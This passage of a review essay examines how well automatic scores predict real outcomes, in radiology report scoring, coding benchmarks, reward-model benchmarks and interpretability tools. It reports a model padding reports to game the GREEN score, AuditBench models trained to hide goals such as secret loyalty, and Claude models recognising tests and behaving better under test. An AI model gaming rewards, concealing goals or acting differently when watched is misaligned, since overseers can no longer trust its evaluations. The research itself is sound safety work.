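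GREEN was more stable than RadCliQ-v1, but its score for a single report could still change greatly. One AI draft missed an old nodule in the left lung and correctly described several things as normal. GREEN gave it 0.833, the score that five matches and one error would produce. When the reference instead summarised the normal findings in a more general phrase, GREEN found no matches and gave the same draft zero.

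Jeong and colleagues suggest that a hospital use references in its own style, since a good report follows local conventions. For general comparisons, they recommend scoring models against several equivalent references and reporting how much the ranking changes. In this example, doing so would have shown that the data didn't establish whether Libra or CheXOne was better.

### Training a model to score well on GREEN

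A score that works reasonably well for comparing models can still fail when developers train a model on it. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted to train report-writing models on preferences without paying radiologists to supply them. They had the model CheXagent write four reports for each of about 80,000 cases, used GREEN to pick the best and worst, then trained the model to favour reports like the best one.

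The researchers tried several training methods and settings. With one common method, the version that scored highest on GREEN wrote reports averaging 140 words, up from 56 before training. Radiologists' reports averaged 58 words. Most of the added text repeated what the report had already said.

GREEN's formula suggests that a model could raise its score by repeating itself. A draft with five matches and one error scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the model states each correct finding twice and the language model behind GREEN counts both, the score rises to 10/11, or 0.91, although the reader learns nothing new. This weakness hardly matters for ordinary drafts because few of them repeat themselves. But training reinforces whatever raises the score, so it can make a rare flaw common, as it did when models were trained on approval from people or AI judges.

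Hein and colleagues corrected for this. When a draft was longer than the reference, they divided its GREEN score by the ratio of the draft's length to the reference's. When they used the corrected score to choose among the trained versions, the average length fell to 69 words. The correction removes the reward for padding, but a developer would still have to look for other ways a model might raise the score.

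They also trained CheXagent on BERTScore, a general text score with no medical knowledge. To compare the results, they averaged several CheXbert scores, which they hadn't used in training. The average was 47.9 before training and reached at most 51.7 with GREEN and 54.6 with BERTScore. For a newer model, CheXagent-2, GREEN did slightly better than BERTScore. So a score that agrees better with radiologists isn't always the better one to train on. However, CheXbert is also an automatic score, and only one radiologist reviewed the trained models' reports, for three cases.

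### Passing tests and getting code merged

Software seems easier to score because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that developers long used to compare coding models, a model gets a real problem report from an open-source project and has to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI gave two reasons: models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Together these faults can reverse a ranking. For example, if a test requires an error message with wording that isn't in the problem report, a model that solves the problem on its own will probably fail, while one that has memorized the original fix will pass.

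A change can also pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions or be hard for the next programmer to understand. When an AI system writes code for other people's projects, its output has to support the maintainers' decision about whether to merge the change into the official code.

Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark around this decision. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask whether the maintainer would "actually merge this PR" (a pull request, or proposed change). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines tests the model hasn't seen with criteria written by a maintainer. They cover whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, whether the code is clean and whether it follows the project's conventions.

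Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 with the same aim. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. The score predicts a maintainer's decision from criteria and is not the share of the model's changes that maintainers merged. The prediction could be wrong if the criteria omit something that matters to the maintainer or give too much weight to something minor.

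The most direct check is to show maintainers changes that have passed the tests, without saying who wrote them, and count how many they would merge. They should also see human-written changes that other maintainers accepted in the past. If they would reject 30% of those too, counting every rejected AI change as a failure of the tests would be unfair. The study could then compare the test results and the FrontierCode scores with the maintainers' decisions on the same changes. Even a merge is an early outcome, because some faults appear only after people start using the software.

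### RewardBench 2

Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes several answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy. Each test item is usually a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and accuracy is the share of items on which the reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder form for most of its 1,865 prompts, with one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the right answer highest, so guessing gives 25%. A model that scores the right answer above a single wrong one 88% of the time would score it above all three only 68% of the time, if its mistakes were independent.

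Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark, RewardBench 2, against best-of-N selection with 113 reward models. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. For each reward model, they calculated how well the language model would have done if the reward model had picked its answers. These results had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

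If both measures are normally distributed, an r of 0.87 means that the higher-scoring of two random reward models is better at selection about 84% of the time. But developers usually have to choose among a few good models, which is harder. Among models whose benchmark scores vary only a quarter as much, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.40, and the higher-scoring model would be better only 63% of the time.

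RewardBench 2 was much less helpful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models and averaged its results on nine benchmarks. The average before this training was 54.1. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to averages of around 60. Some reward models with high scores did badly because they came from a different model family than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. The researchers conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but doesn't guarantee it.

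### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the size of the differences between them.

Suppose a language model gives one of two answers to a question and is right with probability p. The reward model gives r₁ to the right answer and r₀ to the wrong one, so the average reward is pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀. Training adjusts the log-odds of the right answer, θ = log[p/(1 − p)], in proportion to how much a small change in θ would raise the average reward:

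slope = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

If p is 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.50 give a slope of 0.0025, and scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a slope of 0.2. Both reward models are perfectly accurate, but the language model initially learns 80 times faster when the scores are further apart. The variance of the reward is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)², so it also shrinks as the two scores get closer.

Multiplying every score by 80 would fix this if there were only two possible answers, but a real language model can give countless answers, most of them very unlikely. A reward model might score the likely answers between 0.50 and 0.51 and give very high or very low scores only to answers the language model almost never writes. Putting its scores on a standard scale would then leave the differences between the likely answers small.

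Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(variance of the reward)^(−1/3)

where the variance is over the answers that the language model gives at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result holds for the true quality of the answers as well as for the reward model's scores. For a simplified language model that stores a separate probability for every answer, they also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than one that gets almost every comparison wrong. The inaccurate one succeeds by giving a very high score to a single good answer.

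They also prove that the same reward model can train one language model quickly and another slowly, because the variance depends on which answers the language model tends to give. This helps explain the findings with RewardBench 2. A benchmark that scores reward models on a fixed set of answers can't detect this difference. For best-of-N selection, only the order in which the reward model ranks the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

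Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a small language model, using an existing reward model as the "true" measure of quality. They trained five imperfect reward models on different data mixtures. They also made a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the differences between the true scores without changing their order.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own answers |
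|---|---|---|
| Imperfect, trained only on the language model's own answers | 0.63 | 66% |
| Imperfect, trained only on other models' answers | 0.31 | 59% |
| True quality | 0.26 | 100% |
| True quality with smaller differences | 0.11 | 100% |

Training with the low-variance version improved the language model more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Early on, training with one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training with the true scores. Across the six reward models, improvement after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers included a reward model they had designed to be accurate but slow to improve the language model. Accuracy and variance combined predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

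Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall, because the language model began exploiting their mistakes. In a separate test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the best answers. Based on the theory, developers can therefore check whether a reward model clearly separates their own language model's answers, as well as whether it is accurate.

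### Two judges with similar scores and opposite results

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracies were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks, including a version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per item. The researchers then used each one to train the same smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

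The reward rose steadily in both cases. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the trained model kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, programming and general conversation. With RRM-32B as the judge, its average performance on the same tests collapsed. A developer who looked only at the judges' accuracies and the rising reward would have missed the collapse.

Lai and colleagues think the judges' reasons explain the difference. In one of their examples, someone describes a presentation that went terribly and gets two replies, one sympathetic and one clinical. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A benchmark would count that judgment as correct, yet a model trained on many like it would learn to use bullet points. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark,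 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Across seven judges, they then compared ordinary accuracy with the share of all choices that were correct for the right reasons. On HelpSteer3, the correlation with the trained model's performance was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the stricter measure. Most of that difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations would be 0.81 and 0.90, and six judges are too few to distinguish those figures.

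An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the reasons matter. Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of judge, rewarding some for any correct choice and others only if the reasons were right too. Rewarding correct choices alone raised the larger judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of those choices with the wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47%. The researchers then used the judges to train Qwen3-8B:

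| Judge | Average after training: rewarded for choice only | Average after training: rewarded for choice and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (8 billion parameters) | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Larger (14 billion parameters) | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The improvement is modest but appears at both sizes. It resulted from a change the researchers made, so it is better evidence of cause than a correlation across existing judges. However, Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the judges' reasons, so the stricter measure may partly reward reasoning like Gemini's. Gemini also had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model tested.

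### When a cheap score can replace a direct measurement

How good a score has to be depends on its use. If a hospital is choosing among twenty report-writing models and can afford to test only four in a reader study, it can use an automatic score to discard the worst. A moderate correlation is enough for that, as long as the hospital also tests one or two of the discarded models to check whether it is discarding good ones.

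A developer who wants to skip the reader study altogether needs stronger evidence. The score should have correctly predicted which systems lead to better decisions, using systems that played no part in its design or tuning. Those systems should be as similar to one another as the ones the developer must choose between, and should include the latest kind. The developer also needs to know how often the score picks the wrong system and how much worse the resulting decisions are, because choosing a model that misses small tumours may do far more harm than choosing the second-best of two nearly equal models.

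Training on the score requires a separate check, because training changes the outputs. The developer should assess decisions before and after training, using a measure that was not used in the training, and stop if the score rises while the decisions don't improve. For a report-writing model, radiologists could correct a monthly sample of drafts against the images, with a record of the time they take and the errors that remain.

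RewardBench 2 comes closest to meeting these standards when used for best-of-N selection, although the performance it predicts is itself measured by benchmark scores. There is good evidence that RadMatch can substitute for counting errors in reports, but none yet that it can substitute for observing what doctors do with those reports. FrontierCode is designed around the right decision, and Cognition could strengthen it by publishing how often its scores match maintainers' decisions.

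## Interpretability tools tested on practical tasks

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model, hoping to find faults that don't show in its answers. For several years, they judged their tools mainly by automatic scores that were easy to compute but that few people had checked against any practical use. The best-studied case is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool used for the explanations in the audit by Guo, Ustun and Hullman.

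### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because its value depends on several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that the model stores far more concepts than the list has numbers. On this view, each concept has its own direction (a particular pattern across the whole list), and only a few concepts are active at once.

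An SAE is a separate small network that tries to recover those directions. It turns the list x into strengths h for tens of thousands of possible features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the list as x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns the weights W and b by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h_j

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the active features' strengths, which discourages the SAE from using many of them, and λ sets the balance between the two. The SAE is trained without any labels for what its features should mean. Researchers label a feature afterwards, for instance as legal terminology or DNA sequences, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

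Researchers usually compare SAEs by sparsity, the average number of features active on each token (typically 20 to 200), and by how well they reconstruct the original activity. One measure of reconstruction is loss recovered. The researcher runs the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activity and checks how much worse it predicts the next token. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as

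loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal prediction loss, H* is its loss when the reconstruction replaces the activity, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activity. If these are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, loss recovered is (2.8 − 10) / (2.5 − 10), or 0.96.

That score is nearly perfect only because the baseline, which replaces the activations with zeros, raises the loss so much. A rise of 0.3 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct next token about 26% less probability than before. Loss recovered is also an average over all text, as PSNR is an average over all pixels, so an SAE could lose a feature that matters only rarely, such as one for deception, and its score would hardly change.

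### Better reconstruction without better features

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct any list of numbers perfectly with only one feature active at a time. It would give each possible list its own feature, which would explain nothing.

Real SAEs have a milder form of this problem, called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for mammals and another for pigs. Every mention of a pig should activate both. But the SAE can use fewer active features if the pig feature also carries the information that a pig is a mammal, and the mammal feature stays off for pigs. Reconstruction is just as good and sparsity improves, so the usual training objective encourages absorption and the usual scores reward it. But a researcher who used the mammal feature to find texts about mammals would miss the ones about pigs.

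To see how far the scores could mislead, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored each in eight ways. Besides loss recovered and a measure of absorption, the eight include these tests:

- Sparse probing checks how well one or a few features can classify text, for example by its language or by the profession of the person it describes.
- RAVEL changes features to alter one fact in the model's predictions, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that related facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.
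- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two things, such as profession and gender. The researcher switches off the features most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the features for one category and checks that only the classifier for that category gets worse.

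At typical levels of sparsity, the Matryoshka design, which learns broad and narrow features together, was best on five of the eight scores. But two other designs had better reconstruction at a given sparsity, so a developer who looked only at those usual scores would have rejected Matryoshka. Its advantage may depend on the language model, since it lost its lead on SCR when tested on a much smaller one.

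### Similar scores from random networks

A score should at least differ between a tool that has found something and one that hasn't. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with most or all of the learned weights replaced by random numbers.

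The features were scored by automated interpretability, in which a language model writes a description of a feature from sample texts, then uses it to judge which marked words in other texts activate the feature. For the largest model, the ROC curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, and several reconstruction measures were similar. Loss recovered was not among these measures, because a random model predicts text so badly that the measure is meaningless. The trained and random versions differed more for the smallest models.

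A random network can still give each word its own pattern of activity, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few words. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular words in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The SAEs had therefore found something different in the trained models, but the interpretability score didn't reflect the difference.

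Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead.

| Score | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a single fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The "partly random" SAEs were random to different degrees. In one version, each feature's direction could change during training as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Within that limit, it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to the start, so this SAE could learn a good deal. The comparison is better evidence that the scores are insensitive than that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

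Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The denoisers similarly reduced average error while blurring small lesions. Missing rare features would matter most to someone looking for signs of behaviour that a model rarely shows.

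### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had invested heavily in SAEs, tested them on a task developers already care about, deciding whether a user's request is harmful. They used 4,046 training examples and a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful requests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless requests contained harmful text but asked only how many words it had.

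The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the model's activations. The researchers expected the probe to do well on familiar kinds of prompt, but thought a classifier built on a few SAE features would do better on new ones, because using only a few meaningful features would make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They therefore also tested both methods on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless disguises.

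The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues tested whether the SAE had discarded relevant information by training a linear probe on its reconstruction. The probe did worse by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new ones. If those are differences in AUC, then under the equal-variance model a fall from 0.999 to between 0.95 and 0.96 would cut the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 98% to a little over half.

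*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on a wider range of tasks, with simpler methods matching the apparent benefits of SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, describes how SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers worked harder on the baseline.

The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues in one way, by helping them find a fault in their data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe benefited from the discovery too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found such faults without SAEs.

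The experiment also favors the probe for a more basic reason, which is that someone with thousands of labelled examples already knows what to look for. SAEs need no labels, so any advantage they have should appear when researchers don't yet know what is wrong with a model. One critic of the experiment adds that even with a perfect SAE, a classifier built on a few features might not do much better than a linear probe on new prompts. Smith and colleagues concede that they are now less sure it should do better, partly because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They still cut back their work on SAEs, citing this result and several other disappointing ones.

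### Checking the practical tests

If reconstruction is a poor guide, researchers might rely on tests like those in SAEBench instead. Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, examined six of these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

One check measured how much a test's score for the same SAE varied between runs with different random seeds. Sparse probing with five features varied by 0.3%, while TPP with 50 features varied by 23%. TPP's average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 before a researcher could trust a single comparison between them. Another check tracked SAEs' scores during training. When the researcher switched off 500 features, scores on both SCR and TPP fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

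A test could pass both checks and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also used artificial data with 16,384 known features. Each of the 35 trained SAEs had room for 4,096 features. An SAE's true quality here is the average similarity between its features and the real ones. The table gives the rank correlation between true quality and each test's score, and its columns differ in how many SAE features the test uses or switches off.

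| Test | Fewest features | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common true features. Even at SCR's usual setting of 10 features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the perfect one.

Chanin recommends abandoning SCR and TPP. They account for two of Matryoshka's five wins in SAEBench, so this weakens the case for that design. The most reliable test was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five, but even that test was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. In a comparison of four versions of Matryoshka, only seven of 34 measurements could reliably tell them apart, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. This helps to explain why researchers kept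 using reconstruction scores, which are precise enough to show small improvements even if those improvements don't matter.

The artificial data consist of sparse combinations of fixed directions. SAEs are designed for data with this structure, but real models may not work that way. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so Chanin couldn't check them against known features. SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the artificial data. But a researcher who designs a practical test can still copy the method by checking that the test ranks a tool known to be perfect above one known to be useless.

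### Tools in the hands of an auditor

An alignment audit is closer to how researchers intend to use interpretability tools. The auditor investigates a model without knowing what is wrong with it and has to identify the problem. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each version was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied its other tools. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

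| Tools | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor began, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

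The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. Some tools produced accurate evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the agent. The agent used them too little, couldn't separate their evidence from noise, or didn't turn it into the right hypothesis. Radiologists had similar trouble using accurate AI predictions. A more capable agent might make better use of the same tools, so these results rank combinations of tool and auditor rather than tools alone.

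The measure also does not count false alarms. Every model had a hidden behaviour, and the agent always made ten guesses, so nobody knows what it would have reported about a harmless model. A company with ten suspicions about each model would need another way to check them.

Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, provide the clearest case from 2026 of an interpretability tool helping with a real audit. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal activity in ordinary English, and a second to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In this case, separate tests showed that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved.

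Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found prompts translated into English paired with untranslated answers.

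Anyone with access to the data could confirm that fault, which makes this better evidence than a plausible explanation alone. But the researchers didn't compare auditors with and without the tool, and a search of the training data for mismatched languages might also have found the fault. The paper also doesn't show that the finding changed Anthropic's decision to release the model.

The audit also found signs that the model recognised tests without saying so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions indicated such awareness in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The rate was higher in tests and fell when the researchers made them more realistic. This is only indirect support, because nobody can directly check what a model has recognised.

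In a separate experiment, AI agents with the tool were better than agents without it at finding why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. But the descriptions contain false details. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the general themes more reliable than the specifics. They trust a claim more when it recurs across neighbouring tokens.

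### The dispute over practical tasks

In December 2025 Neel Nanda, who had taken part in the harmful-intent study, and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the whole field should measure its progress on practical tasks. The group thought it had learned little from months of improving reconstruction scores. They said researchers should choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a task on today's models that has an objective result and that, if solved, would be real evidence of progress towards that goal. They call this a proxy task, as a reminder that it isn't the goal itself.

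Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in tests where earlier models had, apparently because it recognised the tests. Researchers found the pattern of internal activity associated with this recognition, and when they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The subtraction itself could have caused some of the bad behaviour, although Nanda and colleagues doubt it. They also note that sparse autoencoders (SAEs), despite all the work on them, were no better at finding the pattern than a simpler method.

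Some critics object that this approach rewards improving a score over understanding a model. They argue that interpretability takes extra work, yet on a practical task it has to compete with simpler methods that ignore the model's internals. Research continues if it beats those methods, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Nanda and colleagues reply that a task can itself test understanding. For example, one team can hide a goal in a model and ask another to find it, or a researcher can use a theory of the model to make a prediction that might turn out false. They accept that simpler methods will sometimes work better, and think researchers should then use them.

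Another objection is that a task can stop tracking its goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit statements of intent to lie. It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception. They advise researchers to check regularly for ways their task could diverge from the goal. A critic replies that they don't say who should do this, when, or how anyone would recognise the failure. Chanin's checks partly answer this, since they exposed flaws in two tests that researchers were already using. But the checks depend on knowing what a perfect tool would find, and nobody knows that for deception in a future model.

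Present tasks may also be unlike future ones. Making a model continue an answer that the auditor began works partly because current models don't resist it, and more capable ones may. AuditBench gives this worry some support. Its three best tools helped mostly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They helped less with models that had learned from examples, and very little when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. One suggestion is to build such resistance into test models. Nanda and colleagues accept this for testing a specific prediction, but prefer real models for open exploration, because artificial ones may have quirks that no future system will share.

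The broadest objection is that important discoveries often come from curiosity without a practical target. On this view, Newton and Darwin couldn't have explained in advance how their work would be useful. Nanda and colleagues agree that part of the field should work this way, but disagree among themselves about how large a part. They think that researchers already do more curiosity-driven work than is useful because they enjoy it, and that advanced AI may arrive too soon for slow methods to help. They recommend that most researchers explore freely for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and then try to show that the result makes something possible on a real task.

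How much open-ended research the field needs depends largely on how soon dangerous systems will arrive, and experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can't settle that. The record of SAEs is also weaker evidence against curiosity-driven research than it may seem, because many SAE researchers were competing to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, which was neither a practical task nor an open search for how models work.
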